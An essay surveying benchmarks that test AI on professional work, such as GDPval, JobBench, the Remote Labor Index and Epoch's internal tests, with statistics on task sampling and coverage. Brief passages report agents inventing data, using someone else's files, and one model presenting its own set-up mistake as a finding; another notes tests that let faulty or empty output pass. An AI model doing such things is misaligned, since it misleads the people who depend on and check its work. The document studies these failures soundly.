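A marked exam depends less on a rater's opinion. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) used language models to write and automatically mark practical exams for O*NET tasks. The researchers began with 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and software each task's exam would need, and the researchers kept tasks that a model could do remotely with only text and data.

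149 tasks (7%) qualified, with a share of about 10% in business and finance and 4% in computing. The share was low partly because Claude classified exams for at least three-quarters of the tasks in each group as needing images. The 7% is the share of tasks the researchers could examine in this format, and it doesn't measure how much of the work AI can do. Mertens and colleagues got usable text instances for 61% of O*NET, including tasks from manual occupations, because they allowed a task to be turned into a written exercise about it.

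For each exam, a model wrote the instructions, made up materials such as a sales dataset, specified the form of the answer, and produced an answer key and a program to mark submissions. An exam counted as valid only if its own answer key got full marks and it passed several other checks, such as not relying on an invented website. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%. One rejected exam was meant to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but it relied on candidates' own reports of whether their corrections had worked.

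Thirteen models took the exams, and the best had median scores between 75% and 79%. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, compared with 66.5% for those from 2025. Much of this improvement came from following instructions about the form of the answer. GPT-4o failed to submit a valid answer 49% of the time, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed less than 2% of the time. The average failure rate was about 34% for the 2024 models and 5% for the 2025 ones. If invalid submissions scored zero, as the score distributions suggest, valid ones averaged roughly 62% and 70%, a gain of about eight points instead of 26. Invalid submissions are useless to an employer, but they are much easier to fix than an inability to do the work.

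Scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the exam. On the 13 tasks for which all three models wrote a valid exam, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on Gemini's exams, 54% on its own and 26% on o3's. The tasks were the same each time, so these scores don't measure the share of that work Claude could do. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the models ranked similarly whichever one wrote the exam.

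Results for single tasks are even less certain, because each had at most three exams. On two similar tasks listed for online merchants, models averaged 81% on calculating purchase subtotals, taxes and shipping costs, but 13% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses. The second task may be harder for AI, or its exams may contain mistakes that the automatic checks missed. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that no people have taken the exams, and suggest hiring freelancers to do so. If experienced merchants also scored about 13% on the revenue exams, the problem would be with the exams.

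## Tests built from professionals' own projects

A test that starts from work a professional has already finished doesn't need invented sales figures or an untried answer key. Since 2025, several teams have collected such work, usually along with the files the professional used. Their tests are much closer to real jobs than short written exercises are, but they contain far fewer tasks because each one costs far more to prepare and mark.

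### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* to compare AI's work with that of experienced professionals (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, after weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency.

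Professionals in these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and used those for its main results.

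Experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, spending over an hour on each comparison. They could sometimes guess who or what had produced a deliverable, since a few of Grok's answers contained its name. An AI model's score is the share of comparisons in which experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports GDPval scores above 70% for newer models.

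The score of 47.6% is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was rated as good as or better than the professional's, not the share of tasks it could do. If its work were exactly as good as the professionals', it would score somewhat above 50%, because it would win as often as it lost and ties count in its favour. One professional's work would lose to another's about half the time. The comparison doesn't show whether either piece of work is acceptable, and an employer might be happy with the worse of two good reports. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

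AI that often fails can still save time. Suppose an expert spends an hour reviewing AI's attempt at a seven-hour task, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task by hand. If the chance that it is good enough is p, the expected time in hours is

1 + 7 × (1 − p).

With p at 0.476, this comes to 4.7 hours, which saves a third of the time. The AI saves time as long as p is above one in seven. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed similar arrangements and also found potential savings of time and money. The calculation here assumes that the expert notices every bad result, which is harder when the AI has made something up.

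GDPval leaves out physical work and anything that requires extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. It would probably exclude the building firm's payroll because that work involves personal data and proprietary software. It would also exclude the payment with the deduction for the cracked floor, which requires extensive unwritten knowledge and communication with other people.

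### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects from 23 fields. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

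The odds of success therefore rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold increase in just over a year, while the odds for the written tasks of Mertens and colleagues grew about 1.5-fold a year. One likely reason is that a client needs every part of a project to be right, as in the O-ring model. If a project had 20 independent parts, raising the success rate on each from 83% to 95.7% would raise the share of completed projects from 2.4% to 41.5%, so fairly steady improvement in the parts can look like a sudden jump in what AI can deliver.

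The index is the most direct evidence here about freelancers, because it uses work that clients bought, but it is weaker evidence about employees. A client who hires a freelancer has already separated the project from the rest of the firm's work and explained it to someone outside the firm. The building firm would not advertise the cracked-floor payment as a project, because writing the brief would take longer than phoning the foreman.

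### Work that people want to hand over

JobBench tests AI on tasks that workers want it to do. Li and colleagues used Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the O*NET tasks of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to do them. The researchers kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and selected 35. They then kept only tasks that scored above 3 and that they could turn into digital exercises with checkable results. This excludes physical work and work that people would rather do themselves, which may include some of the most valuable parts of their jobs.

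JobBench is less directly based on past projects than GDPval. Experts recruited online drafted its 130 tasks with help from AI. In the main set, the harder half of the tasks, just over half of the reference files come from real public records and the rest are synthetic. But JobBench's tasks require more searching and cross-checking than GDPval's. In GDPval, for example, a reporter's task is to edit a story using a prepared packet of sources. In the JobBench version, the agent must compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at risk and prepare material for publication.

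The marking is also stricter. Each task has an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. If w_r is the weight of chain r, and z_r is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the chain and 0 otherwise, the task's score is

(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …).

One wrong step therefore loses the marks for the whole chain. If every chain had six criteria and an agent met each one independently 88% of the time, it would score about 46% (0.88⁶). Newer models have since appeared, but among those tested, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code had the highest score on the main set, at 45.9%. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software scored 42.7%, and no model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%.

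Li and colleagues also had agents attempt each candidate task several times, and kept it only if the attempts together earned credit for more than 90% of its chains. This works well for catching faulty marking schemes, but it also removes tasks that are beyond all current agents. The 45.9% score therefore covers only work that AI can do at least piecemeal, and could overstate performance on everything that workers want to hand over.

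Agents' Last Exam (2026) is another broad test of agents. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, group it with GDPval as a test whose fields were chosen by their share of GDP or from O*NET's classification. They think choosing fields this way is a mistake, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the most powerful models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate.

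That is a sensible choice for tracking the most capable models, but it leaves out work that matters for forecasting displacement. If a cheap model can reconcile a building firm's accounts, bookkeepers' jobs are at risk even though nobody would pay for the best model to do it.

### One organisation's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work. Researcher Anson Ho began with a small test, giving agents the three tasks mentioned earlier. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents failed all three, although Ho expected AI to manage them by the end of the decade.

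The larger test in October 2026 gave six models 11 tasks. These included graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. In this respect the test was harder than the job, because a new employee could ask a colleague what the instructions meant.

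Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of them on average, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person checking its report would have had to notice the mistake in the set-up, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, so most of the work would have remained even though the model met most of the requirements.

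*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard benchmarks. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the main findings.

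Part of the gap between a contractor's standard and an employee's may come from local knowledge, because a contractor usually knows the subject but not how the organisation likes things done. Another part may be that Epoch expects more care from its own staff. Giving a skilled contractor the same tasks and background files as the models would help to separate these two explanations.

The lack of any passes is less striking than it seems. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will tend to show AI failing the rest. The test also had only 11 tasks. A model that could do a randomly chosen fifth of Epoch's work to the required standard would still have about a 9% chance of failing all 11 (0.8¹¹).

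Of these tests, Epoch's comes closest to measuring work specific to one workplace, but Epoch is an unusual workplace. Its employees study AI, write about it and design charts, and they know how to instruct a model. A small building firm might have much messier files and nobody who can write down what a good result looks like, though its standards for a spreadsheet might also be lower.

### How agents do the work

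A score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people and four AI agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks, including checking attendance data, modelling share prices and designing a logo. For the people, they recorded every click and keystroke, along with screenshots. Software then divided each recording into steps such as "format the spreadsheet", so the researchers could match the people's steps to the agents'.

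The agents wrote computer programs for almost everything, even visual work such as design, where people mostly used ordinary software and looked at the screen as they went. This helps explain some odd failures in GDPval. GPT-5 often produced documents by running code without looking at the result, and more than half of its PDFs had stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its files into images and inspect them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model's score rose by five percentage points, though its knowledge of the occupations hadn't changed.

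Newer models are also better at operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. An agent that uses the same screens as a person can check the layout of its work as it goes, and may cope better with a firm's old accounting program.

Wang and colleagues worried most about failures that were harder to see. Agents sometimes made up data to deliver something plausible. When they couldn't read a user's file, they sometimes used a different one they found online. A bookkeeper given neat accounts based on someone else's bank statement might take longer to discover the problem than to do the reconciliation herself.

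The agents were at least 88% faster than the people and at least 90% cheaper, but produced worse work. Correcting that work may take more time than the AI saves. In the recordings of people using AI, those who used it to help with parts of their normal routine worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed over whole processes were 17.7% slower, mainly because they had to check and correct the results. The study covered only 16 tasks and used agents from 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's savings, but test scores still leave out the time people spend checking.

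AI may not be able to take over all of the checking either. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. JobBench uses a language model as its marker, but has it check specific facts and calculations instead of overall quality, which should leave less room for this bias. When Li and colleagues compared their cheap marker with a stronger one, the scores differed by less than 0.7%.

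### Why the scores differ

The table gives the first and most recent leading results for the four main tests.

| Test | Source of the tasks | What the score measures | First leading result | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Comparisons in which AI's work is at least as good as the professional's | 47.6% (2025) | Above 70% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Projects on which AI's work is at least as good as the professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
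| JobBench, main set | Tasks that workers want to delegate in 35 occupations | Weighted share of reasoning chains with no mistakes | 45.9% (2026) | 45.9% (2026) |
| Epoch AI | One organisation's regular work | Share of the requirements for employees | 65% (October 2026) | 82% (November 2026) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests define success differently. Suppose AI does ten projects, each with ten requirements, and meets nine requirements on each. The same work would score 90% on a marking scheme like Epoch's, but zero if a client accepted only projects that met every requirement. It would score 100% if professionals met eight requirements on each project and graders preferred whichever version met more.

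GDPval and the Remote Labor Index define success similarly, since both compare AI with a professional, but the best scores in autumn 2025 were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Most of that gap must therefore come from the tasks or from how strictly the judges applied the standard. Many freelance projects produce a large or unusual file that one fault can make useless. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of the failed projects in 2025 fell below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

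Which model does better also depends on the file type. In GDPval, GPT-5 did better on plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. A law firm or a design studio therefore couldn't choose a model from an average across all file types. But occupations that use plain text also tend to involve different kinds of task, so the file type may not be the only cause.

The amount of context in the instructions also matters. GDPval supplies all the information a task needs, whereas real workers often have to find out what someone wants and where the information is. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. JobBench supplies the information but spreads it across files that may contradict one another, and Epoch gives the agent a workspace to search. A GDPval-style version of the cracked-floor payment would have to mention the foreman's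 agreement, as would a self-contained exercise like those of Mertens and colleagues. A JobBench-style version might put the agreement in one file and the original invoice in another.

Li and colleagues ran some of the same models on GDPval and on both halves of JobBench. The models scored above 70% on GDPval and below 40% on JobBench's main set, and their scores on the easier JobBench tasks fell in between. The main set also took agents longer and required more tools. Since the models were the same, the gap comes from the tests, but the tests differ in context, length and marking all at once. Marking GDPval deliverables with JobBench-style chains would show how much of the gap comes from marking alone.

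The software used to run a model as an agent also affects its score. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on JobBench's main set in Codex, 34.6% in OpenCode and 33.1% in OpenClaw, so one agent's result may not be the limit of what its model can do.

### Hard tasks and rare tasks

None of these tests was designed to show whether AI struggles with rare tasks, so a low score doesn't establish that it does. GDPval's reviewers rated how representative each task was, which favours common work. JobBench chose tasks that workers wanted to hand over, many of which are probably frequent chores. Epoch picked tasks its staff do regularly, though these may be very rare in the economy as a whole.

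The Remote Labor Index also gives a reason to doubt that earlier agents failed because the projects were rare. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, although freelance projects didn't become more common in that time. Better models could overcome much of whatever had made the projects difficult.

Rare tasks could still be harder on average, perhaps because they are longer or because nobody has written down how to do them. Length alone could create a gap. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, no matter how rare they are, and that four-fifths of common tasks are short but only one-fifth of rare ones are. AI would then succeed at 72% of common tasks and 48% of rare ones.

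| | Short tasks | Long tasks | AI's overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common work | 80% of tasks | 20% of tasks | 72% |
| Rare work | 20% of tasks | 80% of tasks | 48% |

AI scores 24 points lower on rare work, but rarity itself does not cause the gap. Forecasts depend on what does. If rare tasks are harder because they are longer, progress on long common tasks should carry over to them. If they are harder because they depend on facts that only one foreman knows, that progress might not help much, but giving the AI access to the foreman might help a great deal.

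GDPval offers a way to start separating the two with little extra work. It includes estimates of how long each task takes, and its experts matched their tasks to O*NET's task statements, which have frequency ratings. Researchers could compare frequent and infrequent tasks that take a person about the same time and come with similar files. If the 220 public tasks were split into two equal groups and each task were scored as a success or failure, the groups' success rates would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. With the full set of 1,320 tasks, a difference of about five points would be enough.

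That comparison would cover only tasks that O*NET lists and that experts considered representative. To test how AI handles unusual cases of ordinary tasks, researchers could ask each professional for two examples of the same task that took about equally long, one typical and one that went wrong in an unexpected way. The AI would have access to the same files and people in both cases, and the same expert would judge both results. If the AI did much worse on the second example, that would be direct evidence that unusual work is hard for AI because it is unusual.

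## Whether benchmarks sample the range of work

Each test of professionals' projects covers a few dozen occupations at most. Developers have published many other benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems), which together might fill the gaps if they contain different kinds of work rather than mostly repeating the same ones.

### Matching 43 benchmarks to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. In each benchmark, an AI agent acts step by step in an environment such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble real work.

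Wang and colleagues matched benchmark tasks to two lists from O*NET. One has 23 job families, such as management and legal work, which divide into occupations and then into tasks. The other has 41 general work activities, which they call skills. They used GPT-5 to label each benchmark task with every entry that applied. For example, checking how a firm has categorised its expenses could count as both finance and office support.

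GPT-5 read only 10,288 of the tasks, because many benchmarks are repetitive. WebShop alone has 12,251 shopping tasks, and the three largest benchmarks contain 68% of the total. The researchers took five tasks at a time from each benchmark until further tasks added almost no new categories, and most large benchmarks contributed about 300. Their results therefore give WorkArena, which has 16,833 tasks, no more weight than OfficeBench, which has 300.

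Two people checked the matching on 90 random examples and agreed with GPT-5 on 90.9% of job families and 89.3% of skills, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The paper's appendix describes a larger check, in which three graduate students graded 20 examples from each benchmark and accepted 92% and 93% of the labels. The two descriptions don't match, but the agreement rates are similar. Because the students were grading GPT-5's labels, they may have agreed more often than if they had labelled the tasks themselves.

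The table compares the benchmarks with employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The shares for computing and office work use counts from a newsletter article, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*. They are shares of 19,179 matches rather than of examples, presumably because one example can match several job families.

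| Job family | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US employment | Share of its work that is digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | – |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.4% | – |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of employment, more than twice the official figure. The newsletter counts 5.2 million workers in the field, about 3.4% of all US jobs, so the 7.6% may be a share of digital work alone. The newsletter also lists 676 examples for management, which would be 3.5% of the total instead of 1.4%. With either figure, management's share of the examples is less than half its share of jobs.

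The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, contrasts the benchmarks' focus on programming with the 92.4% of employment in other fields, and The Decoder used a similar figure in its headline, *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding while ignoring 92% of the US*. "Ignoring" is too strong, because more than half of the matches are outside computing, and office work makes up a larger share of the examples than of US jobs. Much of the 92% is cooking, driving and other physical work that these agents aren't meant to do. The gaps in management and law matter more for forecasts, because most of that work is done on computers.

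Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience. A researcher can check a program by running it, but it may take months to learn whether a manager's decision was right. If AI is better at work with results that are easy to check, then choosing tasks for that reason will raise the average score and narrow the range of work.

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. The Decoder reports 6,840 examples of "working with computers" and none of guiding subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues also emphasise that the two most tested skills, getting information and working with computers, account for less than 5% of employment, although their separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. This low share is much weaker evidence of a gap than the absence of work with subordinates and teams. If the shares of all 41 skills add up to 100%, the average skill has 2.4%, so these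 two have about the same share as an average pair.

### What it takes to cover a job family

Wang and colleagues also report each benchmark's coverage, defined as the share of paths through the O*NET list that its examples match. A path runs from a job family down to a single task. GDPval has the highest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, with 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills. Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills.

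Every domain percentage is a multiple of 1/23, and there are 23 job families (47.8% is 11 of 23, and 56.5% is 13 of 23), so these figures can't refer to single tasks. The skill percentages are multiples of 1/41, except for three that are multiples of 1/9 and match a broader layer of the skills list. The appendix doesn't say which layer the calculation used, but the pattern strongly suggests that one matching example is enough to cover a whole job family or skill. GDPval's size supports this, because the O*NET list has 5,806 computer-based tasks, and to cover 47.8% of them, GDPval's 220 public examples would each have to match more than 12 different tasks on average. The newsletter nevertheless describes the 47.8% as a share of work activities.

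GDPval's coverage looks very different at each level of detail.

| Level | GDPval's coverage |
|---|---|
| Job families | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Occupations with computer-based work | 44 of 743 (6%) |
| Computer-based tasks, if each example matches one | At most 220 of 5,806 (4%) |

The measure gives a benchmark with one legal memo the same credit for legal work as a benchmark with 300 varied legal tasks. Li and colleagues' JobBench, which isn't among the 43 benchmarks, has tasks from ten occupational groups and would score about 43%, even though it has fewer than four tasks per occupation. The measure can also score a benchmark too low. The Remote Labor Index scores 21.7% because Wang and colleagues counted only nine of its 240 projects.

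Counting a job family as covered when it has a single example also lets labelling mistakes inflate coverage. ColBench, a software engineering benchmark, apparently covers ten job families, compared with seven for TheAgentCompany, a test of general digital work. ColBench was one of the two benchmarks where the human graders most often disagreed with GPT-5. One of its tasks might be to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as programming. If 8% of its 860 sampled examples were mislabelled, each of those mistakes, about 69 in total, could add a job family. Requiring at least ten examples per family would make the measure much less sensitive to such errors.

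### How much a sample misses

Suppose researchers choose n pieces of work at random, so that a task's chance of selection each time equals its share p of all working time. The chance that they miss the task completely is

(1 − p)^n.

The table applies this to task shares from Bouquet and Sheffi, who assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long. It covers 220 draws, the number of tasks in GDPval's public set, and 1,320, the number in the full set.

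| Tasks, ranked by labour | Expected number among 220 draws | Chance of missing an average task with 220 draws | Chance with 1,320 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (85 tasks) | 40 | 62% | 6% |
| Next 4% (340 tasks) | 59 | 84% | 36% |
| Next 5% (425 tasks) | 35 | 92% | 61% |
| Other 90% (7,641 tasks) | 86 | 99% | 93% |

About 86 of the 220 draws would come from the least common 90% of tasks, because those tasks take up 39% of labour. Those draws could cover at most 86 of the 7,641 tasks in that group. A sample would need about 59,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including a particular task with an average share of labour for that group. Even a particular task with an average share for the most common 1% would probably be missing from a sample of 220.

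Researchers can also estimate how much they have missed without knowing the task shares. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of tasks that appear exactly once, f₁:

share of working time in tasks not yet seen ≈ f₁ ÷ n.

If most draws still produce new tasks, the next one probably will too. With the shares in the table, about 192 of the 220 draws would be the only example of their task, so about 87% of working time would be in tasks the sample missed. With 1,320 draws, the missed share would fall to about 57%.

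The same sample, with 220 draws made in proportion to employment, would include work from an average of 21 of the 22 occupational groups in the official statistics. Its coverage would be about 96% by Wang and colleagues' method, but the tasks it included would take up only about 13% of working time.

The Good-Turing estimate can account for unlisted tasks if the people labelling the sample add a new label whenever they find one. They also have to decide when two pieces of work count as the same task. If they treated every payment as unique, each task would appear only once and the estimate would always be 100%. Grouping payments by the handling they need would put the cracked-floor deduction with other undocumented agreements and separate it from ordinary transfers.

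In their appendix, Wang and colleagues use a related method, Chao1, which estimates the number of unseen categories from how many appear once and how many appear twice. It gives a domain coverage of 77% for GDPval, well above the 47.8% in the main results. The 77% is presumably a share of the categories that more tasks of the same kind would eventually reach. GDPval's selection rules exclude some work altogether, so adding more tasks under those rules would never reveal it.

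### An average is easier to measure than a job

A sample can miss nearly every rare task and still give a good estimate of AI's average success on them, just as an opinion poll can estimate a country's views without asking most of its citizens. If AI succeeded at 70% of the 86 rare tasks, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 86), or about five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 80%, which is narrow enough to rule out that AI usually fails at rare work.

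The average success rate doesn't show which jobs AI could do. Suppose one AI system has a 70% chance of success at every rare task, while another always succeeds at 70% of rare tasks and always fails at the rest. Both would get about 60 of the 86 tasks right on average. But if each worker had ten rare tasks, chosen at random, the first system couldn't reliably do all ten for any worker, while the second could for 2.8% of workers (0.7¹⁰). Researchers could tell the two systems apart by repeating some of the tasks. GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks fell between these two patterns.

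An employer considering replacing one person needs much more evidence about far fewer tasks. If AI succeeds at a task 59 times in a row, the employer can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 95%, because a system with a 95% rate would have only a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of doing so. Testing all 28 of the bookkeeper's listed tasks this way would take 1,652 successful attempts. Even then, AI's chance of completing all 28 without a failure could be as low as 24%.

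Testing the whole job at once takes fewer runs. If AI did a month of the bookkeeper's work 59 times without a failure, that would support a success rate above 95% for the whole month, including the ways one task affects another. But 59 months is almost five years, and one firm's records for that period would include only four or five year-end closes. The employer could get more closes by replaying old records from similar firms, although those records wouldn't reproduce the foreman's phone calls.

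### Correcting an uneven sample

Existing benchmarks don't sample work in proportion to working time, but researchers can partly correct for this by reweighting the results. If W_h is the share of working time in group h, and S_h is AI's success rate on the tested tasks from that group, the corrected rate is

W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + W₃S₃ + …

Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of computing tasks and 50% of all others. If 45% of a test's tasks come from computing, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the average score is 63.5%. Weighting computing by its 3.4% share of employment lowers the score to 51%. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because nearly all the weight now falls on the tasks outside computing. A test with 220 tasks would become about as informative as one with 129 tasks chosen in proportion to employment.

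Reweighting can't produce a success rate for the ten job families that apparently have no examples. It can also give an unrepresentative task much more influence. If a benchmark has only one legal task, that task's result has to represent the work of every lawyer and paralegal.

Researchers can avoid taking too few tasks from small occupational groups by deciding in advance how many to take from each group, a method called stratified sampling. A random sample of 220 tasks in proportion to employment would include about two from law. A stratified sample could take ten from each of the 22 groups and then weight the results by employment. With ten tasks, the estimate for a single group has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but researchers can combine the groups for the overall estimate. For the OECD, Dorsey and Oppler proposed sampling occupations from an official taxonomy and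 asking experts to judge AI's capabilities in each. The same sampling plan would work for testing AI directly, and researchers could also divide each occupation's tasks into common and rare ones to make sure both are included.

The choice of task weights can change the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated time shares for nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks and used them to reweight exposure ratings based on the method of Eloundou and colleagues. This changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, with analytical jobs replacing clerical ones. Exposure fell for most occupations but rose for those already the most exposed. The same time shares could be used to weight benchmark results, although errors in the estimated durations would carry over into those results.

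### What a passing score leaves unchecked

A representative sample can still give misleading results if faulty work passes the marking. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every benchmark publish a one-page record with four fields. The last column of the table below applies these fields to an imaginary test of bank reconciliation.

| Field | What it records | Example |
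|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Record-keeping |
| Tested setting | The files, tools, role and starting point | A bank statement and invoices, but no way to contact the foreman |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | Matched records with a reason for every difference |
| Evaluated result | What the marking checks | Whether the totals agree |

An AI system could pass this test by recording the deduction for the cracked floor as a bank charge, because the totals would still agree. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap if the instructions or the benchmark's claims require the reason for each difference. In that case, the designers should add a check or claim less for the score. If the requirement comes only from the wider workplace, such as a manager's signature on the finished accounts, they call it a scope boundary. The score is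 still valid for what the benchmark was designed to measure, but it doesn't show that AI can handle the rest of the process.

Hua and colleagues found a clear evaluation gap in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In one task, an agent must write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts, and all three passed. One uploaded invented users, another uploaded only the first record, and the third scrambled the email addresses. When they added a single comparison with the original file, it caught all three faulty scripts and still accepted the correct solution.

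They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 12 tasks, the tests checked all the content that should have come from the source data. They checked some of it in ten tasks and none in three, so faulty content could pass in 13. In one case, a script that never read the customer service records could upload an empty table, report that there was nothing to archive, and pass all 14 tests. Most of the fully checked tasks involved a single record or value, while 11 of the 13 with gaps involved collections of records, which make up most of bookkeeping.

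The audit shows what faulty work the tests would accept, but it doesn't measure how often AI agents submit such work, so it can't be used to estimate how far published scores are inflated. Hua and colleagues ran faulty scripts for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the others from the test code. But even a moderate rate of false passes could matter more than sampling error. If AI correctly completed half of the 86 rare tasks and the tests passed a quarter of its failures, its expected score would be 62.5%. That 12.5-point error is more than twice the standard error from sampling, and testing more tasks wouldn't reduce it.

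The proposed record could also improve measures of coverage. Hua and colleagues grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 activities, such as troubleshooting, advising and record-keeping, which researchers could use to compare tests across occupations. Their list excludes occupations that need little preparation, which removes about a third of O*NET's statements, and it also lacks the tasks that O*NET lacks. The list is therefore better for describing what a test contains than for measuring what fraction of all work the test represents.

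### Whether ability carries over to untested work

Testing a sample of every kind of work may be unnecessary if AI's abilities carry over from one task to another. Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, uses this idea to build an index called Benchmark-based AI Occupational Exposure (BAIOE). It uses O*NET's tasks to link AI's progress on benchmarks for areas such as language, reasoning and vision to 52 human abilities, and then links those abilities to occupations. If AI improves at an ability that bookkeepers need, their exposure score rises even if nobody has tested AI on bookkeeping.

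Such an index can follow new benchmark results without waiting for another round of ratings. Like Felten's ability scores, it could also reflect some progress on unlisted work. But it depends on correctly linking benchmarks to abilities. A high score on reasoning puzzles might show that AI can reason in general, or only that it can solve puzzles. Even an AI system with the abilities a job requires might fail at the work. It could understand the foreman perfectly and still have no way to find out that he had agreed to a deduction.

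There is reasonable evidence that AI's abilities carry over from one kind of work to another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming could speed up other kinds of work, since software can do tasks in many fields. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* used code for almost everything, including design. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, AI succeeded at between 50% and 69% of tasks in every job family, even though the questions were new, written by GPT-5, and most had little to do with programming. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen steeply, but developers may have trained their models on similar projects, so the rise doesn't show how much of the progress carried over from other work.

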